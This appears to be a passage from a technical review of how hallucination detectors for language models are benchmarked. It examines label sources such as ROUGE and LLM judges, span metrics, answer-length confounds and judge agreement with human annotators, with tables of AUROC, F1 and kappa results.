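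Labelled errors make hallucination detection possible for every countable collection of worlds, provided the detector receives every statement, true and false, with a correct label. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it finds a statement labelled false that the model can produce. If the model hallucinates, the detector finds such a statement after a finite time, and otherwise it never finds one.

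Karbasi and colleagues infer that labelled errors are "fundamentally necessary" for detection. Their theorem is narrower than that claim, because true statements alone are enough for some collections and the detector in the theorem has no access to token probabilities or hidden states. The theorem also concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, which is not in doubt for current models, whereas users want to know whether a particular answer is wrong.

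The detector that succeeds with labelled errors only looks up statements in a list. A probe has a few thousand labels and must judge statements that nobody has labelled, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its accuracy will transfer. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors and how much computation a detector needs, and what happens when some labels are wrong. Wrong labels are common in practice. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their automatic labeller missed about a fifth of them and flagged 16% of the unchanged entities as errors.

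## What a detector's benchmark score measures

Most surveys, like the one by Alansari and Luqman, report a detector's reliability by copying a score from the paper that introduced it. A score of 0.85 indicates a more reliable detector than a score of 0.75 only if both detectors were tested in similar ways, which they rarely are.

For their OpenHalDet benchmark, Li and colleagues looked up how researchers had first tested each of its detectors. The table gives five examples.

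| Detector | Language models | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | GPT-3 | Machine-written biographies |
| SAPLMA | OPT-6.7B, Llama 2 7B | True and false statements on topics such as cities and animals |
| Semantic entropy | LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral models | Five question datasets, including trivia and biomedicine |
| P(True) | Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters | Trivia, arithmetic, programming and other tasks |
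| HaloScope | Llama 2 and OPT models | Four question datasets |

No two rows have both the same models and the same data. A difference between two of the scores could therefore come from the detectors, the models, the questions or the way researchers labelled the answers.

### A score for a detector and a benchmark together

In *Mycelium*, published in October 2026, Belikova and Rykov build this dependence into the definition of a score. They describe a benchmark *B* by six things: its examples *D*, how the errors in them arose, the unit of text that carries a label, the set of possible labels, the rule for assigning them, and the metric μ. The score of a detector *d* is then

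*S*(*d*; *B*) = average over *D* of μ(*p*, *l*), where *p* = Π(*d*(*x*, *y*, *E*)).

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the model's output, *E* is the available evidence and *l* is the benchmark's label. Π converts the detector's result into a prediction *p* in the benchmark's format.

The conversion Π can change the score even when the detector's output stays the same. Suppose a claim-by-claim detector checks an answer about *Frankenstein*, supports two claims and refutes a third, the date 1790. The benchmark has one label for the whole answer, so Π must turn these three verdicts into one prediction. That prediction is "hallucinated" if Π requires only one refuted claim, but "correct" if it requires a majority.

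Taken literally, the formula fits accuracy better than it fits AUROC or F1, the measures most papers report. AUROC compares pairs of answers and F1 combines totals, so neither is an average over single examples. The argument still applies to both because they depend on the same six things.

Belikova and Rykov conclude that scores from two benchmarks are directly comparable only if the meaning of the labels, the unit, the label set, the conversion, the metric and the examples are all "sufficiently compatible". They don't give a test for sufficiency, so the list is more useful for finding reasons to distrust a comparison than for approving one.

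### How the errors arose

Belikova and Rykov distinguish three origins of the errors in a benchmark. Natural errors are ones a model made while doing an ordinary task, as in RAGTruth. Semi-natural errors are also a model's own, but researchers created conditions that made them common. In PsiloQA, for example, the model had to answer questions without a text it needed. Synthetic errors are ones researchers introduced by altering a text or instructing a model to write a false answer. HaluEval, a popular benchmark from 2023, contains false answers written on instruction.

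The origin of the errors can matter more than the choice of detector. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the same detectors on HaluEval and on natural errors from RAGTruth and their own benchmark, Trivia+ (*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, 2026). The table gives F1 on questions that come with a source text. The last row gives the F1 from flagging every answer, calculated from the share of hallucinated answers in each test set (about 50%, 18% and 35%).

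| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Trivia+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained on labelled answers | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| SelfCheckGPT, with samples from Claude | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |
| Flagging every answer | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

The trained detector was almost perfect on HaluEval, probably because false answers written on request have a recognisable style. A plot of the text representations supports this explanation, since the false answers in HaluEval form a separate group, while those in the other two datasets are mixed with the true ones. On Trivia+, the trained detector did slightly worse than a prompted model given no training examples.

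Part of the drop between columns occurs because F1 is lower when errors are rarer, even if the detector works equally well. SelfCheckGPT's F1 fell from 0.869 on HaluEval to 0.346 on RAGTruth, but the F1 from flagging every answer would also have fallen by more than half. SelfCheckGPT was clearly useful on HaluEval and barely better than flagging every answer on RAGTruth.

Teacher forcing, in which researchers pass ready-made answers through a model instead of letting it write its own, can also inflate a detector's score. According to *PARALLAX* (2026), it raises AUROC by up to 0.43 on four of six widely used datasets, and most established detectors fall to near chance once the test controls for it. Two detectors trained on hidden states, one of them SAPLMA, still reached 0.91 on the HaluBench dataset.

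### Which errors have labels, and in what unit

HaluEval labels an answer as hallucinated or not. RAGTruth also records whether an error contradicts the source or adds information the source doesn't support, and whether it is obvious or subtle. On a benchmark with only two labels, a detector that finds contradictions but misses every unsupported addition can score well or badly depending on the mix of errors, and readers cannot tell why from the score.

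Some label sets also include labels that others lack. The dataset ANAH has a label for sentences with no checkable fact. FaithBench, a set of labelled summaries, has one for benign hallucinations, which are unsupported but acceptable to a reader. The correct election year that a summariser added to its summary of the article on Zac Goldsmith might be one of these. A researcher who reduces FaithBench to two labels has to decide whether a detector should flag such additions.

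A benchmark may label whole answers, marked passages (spans) or claims. A program can convert span labels into answer labels, for instance by flagging any answer with at least one marked span, but not the reverse, because an answer label does not locate the error. Labelling claims also requires choosing how to split the text.

### One set of marks under different metrics

Even benchmarks that both use marked passages can score the same marks differently. Suppose an answer says that Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* "in 1790". An annotator marks "in 1790" and a detector marks "1790". The detector gets a score of 0 under an exact-match metric, but 0.73 under character F1, which measures the overlap between the marked characters.

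Belikova and Rykov propose a third option, Span Coverage F1, which gives full credit if the passage the detector marks lies inside the one the annotator marked. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the detector's passages that lie entirely within one of the annotator's, and recall, the share of the annotator's passages that contain at least one of the detector's. The score is 1 in the example, but it would be 0 if the detector had marked "in 1790" and the annotator "1790".

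The comparison of metrics used 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition dataset that keeps every annotator's marks. One annotator's marks served as the prediction, in place of a detector's output. The reference was either the characters that a majority of the other annotators had marked or those that at least one of them had marked (the union). In a separate test, the prediction was a single character inside each reference passage.

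| Metric | Majority reference | Union reference | One character per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

When the reference widened, exact-match F1 fell by three-quarters and Span Coverage F1 nearly doubled for the same predictions. The two metrics would therefore support opposite conclusions about which reference the annotators agreed with better. In the first column, a person who had read the same guidelines as the others scored only 0.288 on exact match, so a detector with a similarly low score may be locating errors about as well as a person does.

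The last column shows that the new metric can be gamed. Marking one character per passage earned a perfect score while covering only 3.1% of the reference characters. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting the metric alongside a measure of overlap.

### Labels from word overlap

For short questions, researchers usually need a label for each of thousands of answers, and many have obtained them by comparing each answer with the dataset's reference using ROUGE. The common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If the answer has *a* words, the reference has *r* words and the shared sequence has *m* words, then

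ROUGE-L F1 = 2*m* / (*a* + *r*).

An answer below some cut-off counts as hallucinated. Valjakka and colleagues list the rules that the papers behind five detectors used.

| Detector | When an answer counts as correct |
|---|---|
| Semantic density | ROUGE-L above 0.3 |
| SAR | ROUGE-L above 0.5, or similarity of sentence embeddings above 0.5 |
| EigenScore | ROUGE-L above 0.5 and, as a separate measure, embedding similarity above 0.9 |
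| Local intrinsic dimension | ROUGE-L of at least 0.5, with 0.3 and an entailment model as further checks |
| Semantic entropy, on sentence-length answers | GPT-4 decides that the answer means the same as the reference |

Small differences between these rules can reverse a label. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the number of episodes in a television season, where the reference is "24 episodes" and the answer is "23 episodes". The texts share one word out of two, so ROUGE-L is exactly 0.5. The wrong answer counts as correct if the rule is "above 0.3" or "at least 0.5", but as hallucinated if the rule is "above 0.5".

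ROUGE-L can also label correct answers as hallucinated. In another of their examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model's answer is a 12-word sentence that names Jane Austen and gives 1813 as the year of publication. ROUGE-L is 2/13, or 0.15, so the answer counts as hallucinated at every cut-off in the table. When the reference is one word and an answer of *a* words contains it, the score is 2/(*a* + 1). Any such answer therefore counts as hallucinated if it has six or more words at a cut-off of 0.3, or four or more at a cut-off of 0.5.

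Lowering the ROUGE cut-off improves agreement with human labels, but not by much. Valjakka and colleagues tried every cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 against human labels for 900 answers. The best cut-offs for the three models that wrote the answers were 0.03, 0.06 and 0.07, far below those used in the detector papers. At those values, Cohen's kappa was still only 0.40–0.48, compared with 0.81 between two people, and most of the remaining errors were hallucinations that ROUGE missed.

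Ji and colleagues reported in 2022, two years before the detector papers in the table appeared, that conventional measures of writing quality, including ROUGE, correlate poorly with human judgements of hallucination. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni (2025) tested six groups of automatic hallucination metrics on the output of 37 language models and found that the metrics' results often differed from human judgements.

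### Two hundred answers labelled by people

Janiak and colleagues measured how much ROUGE labels had distorted detectors' results. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. They labelled every answer twice, once with a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3 and once with an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, which compared the answer with the reference.

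To find out which labels were better, three annotators labeled 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and refusals were counted as incorrect. The annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.80. They judged 70 of the 200 answers wrong, a count calculated from the rate the paper reports.

| Label source | Answers flagged | Wrong answers among them | Right answers among them | Kappa with people |
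|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.3 | 167 | 67 | 100 | 0.14 |
| LLM judge | 91 | 67 | 24 | 0.72 |

ROUGE caught nearly all the wrong answers, but only because it flagged most answers. Its precision was 0.401, meaning that 40% of the answers it flagged were wrong. These figures support the paper's abstract, which calls ROUGE's precision extremely low, but not the main text, which calls it high and concludes that ROUGE fails to detect many hallucinations.

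Janiak and colleagues chose the 200 answers for disagreement between ROUGE and the judge, so conflicts were clearly over-represented. The two must still have agreed on at least 64 answers, since each flagged 67 of the same 70 wrong ones, although an appendix implies that they disagreed on all 200. Whenever two labels conflict, one of them is wrong, so ROUGE and the judge probably both make fewer errors on ordinary answers than they did here.

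ROUGE and the judge also often disagree in the full data. When Mistral answered NQ-Open without seeing example answers, 7.8% of its answers were correct according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge, so the two disagreed on at least 31% of the answers.

### Six detectors under two sets of labels

Janiak and colleagues then scored six detectors against both sets of labels. Three are uncertainty scores: perplexity, length-normalised entropy and semantic entropy. The other three use hidden states. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states vary between sampled answers, while LogDet and eRank measure how widely the hidden states of a single answer spread out. The table gives AUROC on NQ-Open, without example answers in the prompt. The last row is a baseline that rates longer answers as more likely to be hallucinated.

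| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.521 | 0.605 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.511 | 0.515 |
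| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

Among the six detectors, perplexity with Mistral fell the most, from an AUROC of 0.852 to 0.584. The paper describes this as a drop of 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower score. Relative to the starting score, the fall is 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because an AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Perplexity's margin above that level shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, so it lost about three-quarters of its apparent ability to detect errors.

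Changing the labels also changed the ranking. For Mistral, semantic entropy came first of the six detectors with judge labels but fourth with ROUGE labels, behind eRank, EigenScore and perplexity. A researcher choosing a detector from the ROUGE results would have picked eRank, which Janiak and colleagues had themselves adapted to detect hallucinations. They present it as an example of how ROUGE can mislead detector developers.

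Averaged over the three datasets, three of the six detectors scored slightly or clearly higher with judge labels when Llama wrote the answers, so their conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" is too strong. Scores fell much more with Mistral, which tended to write long answers despite an instruction to be brief. Including five short example answers in the prompt reduced the gap between the two sets of labels for most detectors. With these examples, the perplexity detector's score on Llama's answers averaged 0.78 under both sets.

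The 0.852 may not mean what it seems to, because the researchers may have reversed the scores of detectors that ranked answers backwards. Perplexity rose with answer length for Llama (a correlation of 0.84) and fell with it for Mistral (−0.42). ROUGE labels treat long answers as wrong, so perplexity should have done well on one model and badly on the other if it was used in the same direction for both. It did well on both, and no AUROC in the paper is below 0.5.

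### Answer length as a baseline

With ROUGE labels, answer length had a higher AUROC than all six detectors for both models. To see how this can happen, suppose a model gives four correct answers of 2, 4, 8 and 12 words to questions with one-word references. With a cut-off of 0.3, ROUGE labels the two longest as hallucinated. Ranking the answers by word count puts those two at the top, so word count has an AUROC of 1.0 even though all four answers are correct.

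Any detector that tends to score long answers higher benefits in the same way. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, while semantic entropy's was 0.44 and 0.63. This probably explains why EigenScore's performance fell more than semantic entropy's when the labels changed.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this point in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. If the same factor biases both the detector and the labels, the AUROC ranking shifts systematically, so a larger test set does not fix it. They checked this with eight uncertainty methods, four models, four datasets and seven ways of labelling answers, and found that LLM judges were the labelling method least biased by length.

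Janiak and colleagues also lengthened Mistral's answers without adding information, by repeating sentences, and scored the results against ROUGE labels again. On NQ-Open, AUROC rose from 0.852 with no repetition to 0.935 with one and 0.964 with four.

Length is still informative with better labels, but much less so. The next table shows average AUROC over the three datasets, using judge labels and prompts that include example answers.

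| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between samples | 0.751 | 0.610 |

For Mistral, the average length of ten samples did better than every detector except semantic entropy. The paper's introduction makes a stronger claim, that simple length measures "rival or exceed" detectors like semantic entropy. In these results, the best length measure beat semantic entropy in one of the six model-dataset combinations and tied it in another.

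A correlation between length and error may be real rather than an artefact. A longer answer has more room for a mistake, and Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model that starts with an error tends to add further errors to stay consistent with it. Agnimo and colleagues found a similar pattern on RAGTruth, where people had marked the errors. A user could reasonably treat an unexpectedly long answer as a warning sign. But counting words takes almost no computation, so a detector that needs ten samples or access to hidden states should have to outperform a word count. Few papers report that comparison.

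### The same conditions for every detector

The obvious remedy is to test all detectors on the same answers with the same labels. Chen and colleagues list seven features a benchmark for this purpose should have: natural errors, test labels verified by people, long source texts, training labels with realistic mistakes, both contradictions and unsupported additions, answers from several models, and several subject areas. None of the 23 benchmarks they examined has all seven.

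Chen and colleagues find that none of the 23 benchmarks meets all their requirements, but this is less serious than it sounds. By their assessment, none has realistic mistakes in its training labels, and that requirement alone excludes all 23. It is also the least essential requirement for someone who only wants to know how well a finished detector works. Chen and colleagues consider natural errors and human labels the two indispensable properties, and several of the benchmarks, including RAGTruth, have both.

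Their own dataset, Trivia+, meets all seven criteria. It contains 3,224 answers, each labeled by two to six annotators. The source texts average 9,300 characters, about seven times as long as those for RAGTruth's questions, and the longest has 94,000. Long texts were hard for both people and detectors. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was correct about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were correct 89% of the time. Between texts under 1,000 characters and those over 5,000, F1 fell from 0.725 to 0.504 for the trained Mistral detector and from 0.712 to 0.621 for the prompted judge.

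A weakness of Trivia+ is that it excludes errors that closely resemble the reference, like "23 episodes". To collect more hallucinations for the same annotation effort, Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which one model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1. They found that the AUROC of detectors differed by at most 0.05 between levels of ROUGE, but they could only check this on the answers they had kept.

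Chen and colleagues also replaced the human test labels with labels from a language model. The F1 of a judge prompted with a few examples rose from 0.692 to 0.929, apparently because the labels came from almost the same judge, prompted without the examples. The two judges made many of the same mistakes, and these shared mistakes were scored as correct.

OpenHalDet also gives every detector the same answers and labels, but it covers 16 detectors and many more kinds of task. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on six kinds of task. PRISM is a probe that reads the hidden states after a prompt designed to bring out whether the text is true.

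| Detector | Questions | RAGTruth | Summaries | Mathematics | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.708 | 0.644 | 0.783 | 0.638 | 0.832 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment model | 0.737 | 0.713 | 0.644 | 0.810 | 0.554 | 0.665 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.513 | 0.521 | 0.509 | 0.666 | 0.602 |
| EigenScore | 0.620 | 0.565 | 0.508 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.622 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.780 | 0.666 | 0.833 | 0.712 | 0.932 |
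| MIND | 0.775 | 0.652 | 0.618 | 0.841 | 0.640 | 0.922 |
| PRISM | 0.820 | 0.802 | 0.677 | 0.811 | 0.678 | 0.875 |

Four different detectors lead on these six tasks. EigenScore is the best of all 16 on code but close to guessing on summaries, where no detector reaches 0.68. Scores also depend on the model, with PRISM's score on RAGTruth falling from 0.802 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.603 with Qwen3 8B. Even under uniform conditions, a survey therefore can't summarize a detector's reliability in a single figure.

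Uniform conditions also don't guarantee correct labels. GPT-4o mini labelled every answer in OpenHalDet, including programs from two datasets that come with tests. Li and colleagues could have run those tests instead. They left out refusals, whereas Janiak and colleagues counted them as hallucinations. This choice can affect many answers, since Llama refused 22% of the SQuAD questions when its prompt included examples. OpenHalDet cites Janiak and colleagues but has no answer-length baseline, so it is unclear how many of its detectors would beat one.

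Tests that share a dataset name can also differ. OpenHalDet's version of RAGTruth uses new answers to the original prompts, labeled by GPT-4o mini. SAPLMA scores 0.780 on this version with Llama 3.1 8B. Its published score on the original Llama 2 7B answers, which have human labels, was 0.704. *PARALLAX* reports that every method it tested on RAGTruth scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

Pooling different tasks can distort a comparison even when every detector is tested the same way. Cherif ran six detectors on 600 answers from small models in three subject areas, and the highest AUROC across all the answers was 0.688. The hallucination rate was 37 times as high in one area as in another, so a detector could get part of its score by recognising the subject. Dubanowska and colleagues showed this kind of effect for RAGTruth's three tasks.

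### What reached the surveys

Few surveys discuss these results, partly because of publication dates. Janiak and colleagues released their paper in August 2025 and presented it at a conference that November, after Bestetti and colleagues had searched for peer-reviewed work in October. OpenHalDet and the paper by Chen and colleagues date from mid-2026, later than most of the surveys.

Some surveys give only a general warning, without measurements. Kang and colleagues warn about ROUGE, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* points out that benchmarks differ in scope, annotation method and definition of hallucination.

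*Mycelium* was best placed to discuss all three papers, since it appeared after them and addresses the same problem. Belikova and Rykov cite Chen and colleagues only as an example of a benchmark with sentence-level labels, and their reference list includes neither Janiak and colleagues nor OpenHalDet. Their formula includes the labelling rule, but they test only the metric for marked passages. Readers have to consult the original experiments to learn how much a change of labels can affect a detector's score.

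## Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to decide whether a text is correct or supported. Judges do four different jobs. Surveys usually discuss these jobs together, but success in one is weak evidence of success in the others.

### Four jobs with one name

The table lists what a judge receives and returns in each job, and what would show that it does the job well.

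| Job | What the judge receives | What it returns | What would validate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | A question and an answer, sometimes with a source text | A flag or a suspicion score | Human labels on ordinary answers from the model it will monitor, and a comparison with cheaper detectors |
| Claim verifier | One claim and the evidence retrieved for it | A verdict | Human verdicts on the same claim and evidence, and a test with the evidence removed |
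| Label source | A question, an answer and a reference answer | "Correct" or "hallucinated" | Human labels under the same criterion, and a check that its errors are unrelated to those of the detectors under test |
| Grader of explanations | A verdict, its written justification and a scoring guide | A score | Experts' scores under the same guide, and explanations with planted faults |

A judge used to detect hallucinations has no reference answer, because users' questions don't come with one, so it has to rely on a supplied source or on what it learned in training. Kang and colleagues list judges among the common approaches to detection. They also describe a related method, Cross-Examination, in which a second model questions the first over several turns to expose contradictions. Like the sampling methods, Cross-Examination will probably miss a false claim that the first model repeats consistently.

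Language models have had their clearest recent success as judges of hallucination in video. Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026) tested 15 methods in *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*, using 2,000 pairs of statements about videos. One statement in each pair was true, and the other had one detail changed. A method got credit only if it accepted the true statement and rejected the false one, so accepting everything would score zero and guessing at random would score 25%. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 83.63%, while the best of the four purpose-built detectors scored 34.63%. However, AI agents wrote the false statements, so the result may not hold for mistakes that video models make.

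A claim verifier, such as the one in FActScore, receives the evidence and only has to compare it with the claim. Vykopal and colleagues draw what they call a critical distinction between "factuality evaluation", which checks text that a model has already written, and fact-checking systems, which give verdicts on claims. The distinction matters for describing a system's purpose, but the verification step can be identical in both, with the same prompt and evidence. A good test of the verifier in one setting is therefore informative about its performance in the other if the claims are similar.

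A judge that supplies labels is given a reference answer that the detectors under test don't have, so it may label answers well and still be a poor detector without the reference. It also needs an exact labeling rule, which papers do not always provide. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detectors that transfer between language models, counts an answer as truthful if it matches the reference in meaning or declines to answer, and as hallucinated if it commits to something else. Its formal task statement, however, requires the detector to accept any answer that does not contradict the truth. An irrelevant answer could therefore be labeled hallucinated even though the task statement requires the detector to accept it.

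Graders assess how well a system explains its verdict. The review by Rahman and colleagues includes the Justification Flaw Rate, the share of cases in which a model gives the right verdict but its justification is graded three or below out of ten. Vykopal and colleagues describe graders that score whole fact-checking articles for relevance, clarity and presentation of evidence, and others that score how convincing a reply to misinformation is. A convincing reply can be false, so a grader's agreement with people about persuasiveness does not show that it can judge correctness.

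### The surveys on reliability

Rahman and colleagues write that using strong models as judges "often produces results that closely align with human judgments". They also write that such evaluations "require careful validation against human judgments due to reliability concerns", and warn that results can depend on how a prompt is phrased. The two statements are compatible, but neither includes an agreement figure, so readers can't tell how close the alignment is or for which tasks it holds.

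The review cites two studies for the close alignment. One is also its source for the Justification Flaw Rate, so it concerns graded explanations. The review elsewhere cites the other as finding that a suitably trained entailment model can outperform language models at evaluation in a specialised domain. As the review describes them, neither study tested a judge's labels for a detector benchmark.

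Kang and colleagues mention judges twice, as detectors in their introduction and as a source of correctness labels in their chapter on evaluation. They concede that a judge's labels "may be biased by the judge model", but do not estimate the size of this bias or explain how to check for it.

Vykopal and colleagues give the fullest account of how researchers use these judges, based on the 199 papers they surveyed. They report that judges may overrate text from models with similar training data, misread evidence, or give different verdicts when rerun. Researchers respond by comparing judges with human annotators, writing detailed scoring guides, or using several judges. The survey nevertheless concludes that judges' scores "correlate well with human assessments when grounded in carefully designed prompts" and scoring guides, though it cites only one study for this.

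Correlation with human scores is a weak test of a judge whose scores are used as labels. A judge that scores every explanation two points higher than people do correlates perfectly with them, but if a score of five or more counts as "correct", it will pass many explanations that people would fail. Vykopal and colleagues say little about using judges to label data for detectors, because they selected papers on fact-checking.

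All three surveys advise some caution, but none of them measures how often a judge's labels are wrong.

### Nine hundred answers and seven judges

Valjakka and colleagues made that measurement for short-answer questions. They took 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions). Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each answered every question. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness and found hallucinations in 401 of them. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the kappa between the two annotators was 0.808.

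Seven judges then labelled the same answers under different prompts. The support prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicted or did not support, and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. The correctness prompt counted only contradictions and false specific details, stated that "absent from reference" is not the same as "contradicted by reference", and split the decision into a series of yes-or-no questions.

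The next table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the main annotator. Asterisks mark judges that were labelling their own answers.

| Judge | Llama, support | Llama, correctness | Gemma, support | Gemma, correctness | Mistral, support | Mistral, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 | 0.779 | 0.240 | 0.766 | 0.021 | 0.619 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.530 | 0.756 | 0.498 | 0.770 | 0.194 | 0.626 |
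| GPT-5 nano | 0.536 | 0.655 | 0.592 | 0.686 | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.740 | 0.764 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.567 | 0.591 | 0.463* | 0.623* | 0.378 | 0.496 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.313 | 0.483 | 0.376 | 0.607 | 0.213 | 0.428 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.370* | 0.303* | 0.227 | 0.470 | 0.278 | 0.218 |

The correctness prompt gave higher agreement than the support prompt in 19 of the 21 comparisons. The largest change was for GPT-5.4 on Mistral's answers, where kappa rose from 0.021 to 0.619. With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged all 153 answers the annotator considered wrong, but also 144 of the 147 the annotator considered right. It agreed with the annotator on 52% of the answers, and random flagging at the same rate would have agreed on 51%.

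Across all 900 answers, GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the correct answers with the support prompt and only 15% with the correctness prompt, but the number of wrong answers it missed rose from 4 to 47. For Claude Opus 4.7, false alarms fell only from 17% to 11%, and misses rose from 43 to 58.

Claude's stability may not be a virtue. The support prompt told the judges to flag unsupported claims, and many of Mistral's correct answers contained true details that were missing from the short reference. GPT-5.4 seems to have followed this instruction closely, whereas Claude apparently accepted many of the true additions. This helps a researcher who wants to measure factual correctness but wrote the wrong prompt, but it would harm one who wanted to measure support. Valjakka and colleagues did not collect human labels for support, so they can't determine from their data which model judged it better. They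 also do not establish what caused the difference.

The entailment model in the same study applied the support criterion extremely strictly. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers, and its kappa with the annotator was at most 0.053.

Small judges had a different problem. With the correctness prompt, Llama 3 8B missed 117 of the 153 wrong answers from Mistral, although it and the other six judges all passed a test of six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition. Passing a few simple cases therefore shows that a judge can follow the rule, but not that it can recognise errors in ordinary answers.

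### Separating the criterion from the layout

The correctness prompt used a different criterion from the support prompt, and it was also longer and had a decision tree. Either difference could have caused the improvement. To separate them, Valjakka and colleagues wrote two more prompts, one that asked about support with a decision tree and one that asked about correctness in a few lines. GPT-5 mini then labelled all 900 answers with each of the four prompts in a single run. The table gives its kappa with the annotator for each prompt.

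| Criterion | Short prompt | Prompt with a decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Support by the reference | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the criterion from support to correctness raised kappa by 0.305 with the short prompts and by 0.434 with the long ones. Adding the decision tree to the correctness prompt raised it by 0.025, about the smallest difference the experiment could distinguish from chance. Adding a decision tree to the support prompt lowered agreement. The longer support prompt also had a clearer definition, so GPT-5 mini may have applied the unsuitable criterion more strictly. Valjakka and colleagues separately tested an even more elaborate correctness prompt and found no significant improvement for GPT-5 mini.

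The control has one gap, because it changed both the criterion and whether the judge could use outside knowledge. Both support prompts forbade such knowledge, and neither correctness prompt did. The two changes may be inseparable in practice, since a judge can hardly decide whether an added date is true without outside knowledge. But every correctness label then depends partly on the judge's memory.

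Another experiment tested whether true additions were causing the false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues took 140 answers that both annotators had accepted and used GPT-5.6 Sol to delete everything except the part that answered the question. For example, one answer correctly named Melbourne as the city on the River Yarra but also said that it is the capital of Victoria, which was deleted. People checked the shortened answers and rejected two. With the support prompt, GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged 73 of the remaining 138 answers in their original form and 32 in their shortened form. Additions therefore explain more than half of these false alarms.

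### Length, position and self-preference

In a 2023 paper on judging chatbots, Zheng and colleagues described the three biases that come up most often in research on judges. A judge that compares two answers may favour the one in a particular position, the longer one, or the one it wrote itself.

Position bias matters most when a judge ranks two explanations or replies. Researchers can test for it by swapping the order and counting how often the preference changes. The classic form of the bias does not arise when a judge labels one answer at a time, because there is no pair to order.

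**Length.** Judges of correctness can be biased against long answers, the opposite of the usual bias. With the support prompt, they penalised long answers for adding true information. With the correctness prompt, length still made their labels less reliable. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the main annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

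**Self-preference.** A judge that favours its own model's answers should miss more of the errors in them. Two of the judges in the study also generated some of the answers. With the correctness prompt, Gemma missed 33% of the errors in its own answers, compared with 28% for Llama's and 40% for Mistral's. Llama missed 63% of its own errors, 51% of Gemma's and 76% of Mistral's. Both judges therefore missed a larger share of errors in Mistral's answers than in their own. This evidence is weak because both models are small and some models' errors may be harder to spot than others'. Valjakka and colleagues draw no conclusions from these cases, and the results don't rule out self-preference in larger models or in judges that grade style.

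### From agreement to valid labels

Researchers often justify a judge's labels by reporting that the judge agrees with people, but several other conditions must also hold before the labels are good enough to rank detectors.

The agreement figure has to be precise and has to show the direction of the errors. The 84% agreement that Obeso and colleagues found on 50 labels is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 92%. Kappa does not show which way a judge errs. GPT-5 mini with the support prompt had a kappa of 0.498 on Gemma's answers, but it made 68 false alarms and missed 10 errors, so its labels would overstate the hallucination rate by 19 percentage points. Gemma with the correctness prompt had almost the same kappa, 0.496, on Mistral's answers, but it made 15 false alarms and missed 61 errors, so its labels would understate the rate by 15 points.

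Human annotators also have to apply the criterion the benchmark is meant to measure. If two annotators both flag every statement missing from the reference, they could agree almost perfectly with each other and with GPT-5.4 under the support prompt, but their labels would still be wrong for a benchmark of factual correctness.

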